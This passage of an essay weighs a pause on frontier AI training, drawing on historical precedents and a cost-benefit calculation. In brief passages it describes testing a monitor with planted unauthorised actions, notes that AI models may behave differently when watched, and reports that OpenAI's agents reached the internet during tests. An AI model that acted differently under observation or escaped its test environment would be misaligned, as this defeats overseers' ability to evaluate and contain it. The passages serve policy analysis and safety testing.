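The money at stake is also far greater. Boyer's company, Genentech, was founded after the 1974 pause, whereas Anthropic sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. Investors who paid for rapid growth will probably resist a long stop. Amodei concludes that voluntary promises are not enough: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

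The biggest difference is what an experiment could settle. The NIH team fed altered bacteria to mice, and the mice did not fall ill. No experiment of that kind can show whether a future AI system would escape human control, but researchers can test parts of the question. For example, they could plant 3,000 unauthorised actions in a model's records and count how many a monitoring system catches. If it caught them all, the usual statistical rule would put its true failure rate below about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000.

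Catching planted violations would be useful evidence, but real ones may be harder to catch. AI models can also behave differently because someone is watching, which the bacteria in the mouse experiment could not do. A reassuring test of an AI model is therefore weaker evidence than that experiment was.

The type of pause affects which tests are possible. If nobody trains a stronger model, researchers can study only the models they already have. Amodei's waiting period lets a company build the new model and test it before using it for research. This is closer to what NIH did when it made the feared organism under strict containment. It is also riskier than halting training, because OpenAI's models caused their damage during tests.

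### The case for slowing down

Supporters of a pause can argue that people have more often underreacted than overreacted to scientists' alarms. Most of the alarms that proved right drew weak responses, while the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments did little damage even though the fear behind it was mistaken.

This comparison probably makes caution look less harmful than it is, because people can count the victims of a weak response but can't list the medicines that researchers would have invented without a delay. There may therefore have been more than the one clearly excessive response counted here. The 1974 pause is still good evidence, because it was short and held up little research.

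The AI companies' experience supports short pauses. OpenAI needed less than two weeks in September to find out how its agents had reached the internet and to block the route. It could have done that work before the agents got out.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's precautions are still "woefully inadequate". The main disagreement is over how much safety work remains. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small, and he seems to expect a modest slowdown to be enough. Lifland thinks that work would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, a wait of two or three months is useful mainly as practice.

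### The case against a pause

Amodei himself objects that a pause would delay great benefits, especially in medicine. How much it would delay them depends on the pause's scope. Hendrycks's exemptions would protect systems like AlphaFold, and companies could keep selling their present models, so hospitals would keep the tools they have but lose any discoveries that only a more capable general model could make. The civil society moratorium would also withdraw some models people already use.

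Competition with China is a better argument against a long pause than a short one. If only American companies stop, Chinese ones may catch up, and Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose. He also wants the two countries to cooperate on safety, and Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers.

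Rivals could accept the 1963 test ban because each could detect the other's atmospheric tests. Governments would need a similar way to verify a pause in AI development, and it is unclear how well they could tell from outside whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one.

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the same panel as Hendrycks that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Inspectors could watch the few data centres large enough for the biggest training runs without watching ordinary people. But as methods improve, smaller computers can train equally capable models, so a permanent ban would have to cover smaller computers every year. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a short pause on the largest runs but much stronger against an indefinite one.

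David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses with many small custom models cannot. The recombinant DNA guidelines partly support this argument, since biotechnology companies could afford to comply more easily than most universities.

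An exemption for small models would answer much of Sacks's complaint, and a pause on the biggest training runs would restrain only the largest companies. But the exemption would leave a gap, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a small model they have downloaded. Two of Amodei's other positions also fit badly with a plan to protect Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying a safety law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

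### When a pause is worth its cost

These arguments fit the usual test for a precaution, that *p* × *H* must exceed *C*, with one addition. A pause may avert only a share *a* of the harm, so it pays if

*p* × *a* × *H* > *C*.

As before, *p* is the chance of the harm and *H* is its size. Here, *C* is the value of the benefits that a pause would delay or prevent. It excludes customers that one company loses to another, because that is mostly not a loss to society.

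The first case is a harm that people would survive. Amodei fears an attack by AI agents that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the table uses $300 billion for *H*. For *p*, it uses the historical rate of 56% and roughly the two ends of that rate's range. It shows the highest cost at which a pause would still be worthwhile.

| Share of harm averted (*a*) | *p* = 25% | *p* = 56% | *p* = 80% |
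|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.75 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 10% | $7.5 billion | $17 billion | $24 billion |
| 50% | $38 billion | $84 billion | $120 billion |

The answer changes by a factor of about three across the whole range of historical rates, but by a factor of fifty depending on the share of the damage that a pause would avert. The history of other alarms provides almost no evidence about that share, which depends on what engineers would do during the pause. A pause might avert a lot of this damage if they used it to disconnect test environments from the internet, but it would avert very little if they only prepared the next model.

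For extinction, let *H* be 8 billion deaths, not counting future generations. Suppose, as an illustration, that a one-year pause delays medical advances that would have saved a million lives, so *C* is one million. The pause is then worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C*/(*a* × *H*).

| Share of the risk averted (*a*) | Chance of extinction needed for the pause to pay | At 0.38% (experienced forecasters) | At 3% (AI experts) | At 10% (Hubinger) |
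|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5% | No | No | No |
| 1% | 1.25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 0.125% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The historical rate does not apply to extinction, so the table uses forecasts for *p* instead. The first two run to 2100, while Hubinger's covers only the next ten years.

To choose a value for *a*, suppose that learning to control superintelligence will take ten more years of work and that each year helps equally. A one-year pause would then avert about 10% of the risk and be worthwhile on all three estimates. A two-month pause would avert about 1.7%. But each year may not help equally, because a safety method that is 90% finished may provide no protection.

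Whether a pause is worthwhile depends as much on the exemptions as on the odds. If Hendrycks's exemptions preserved nine tenths of the medical benefits, *C* would fall to 100,000 deaths, and every break-even chance in the table would be a tenth as large. The pause would then be worthwhile on Hubinger's and the AI experts' estimates even if it averted only 0.1% of the risk.

The share averted can also be negative. If careful companies stopped and a less careful rival took the lead, the pause would add to the danger, and no value of *p* would make pausing worthwhile. A higher chance that AI is dangerous would then be a stronger reason not to pause alone. This is why Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, would still end the pause if China would not agree to slow down.
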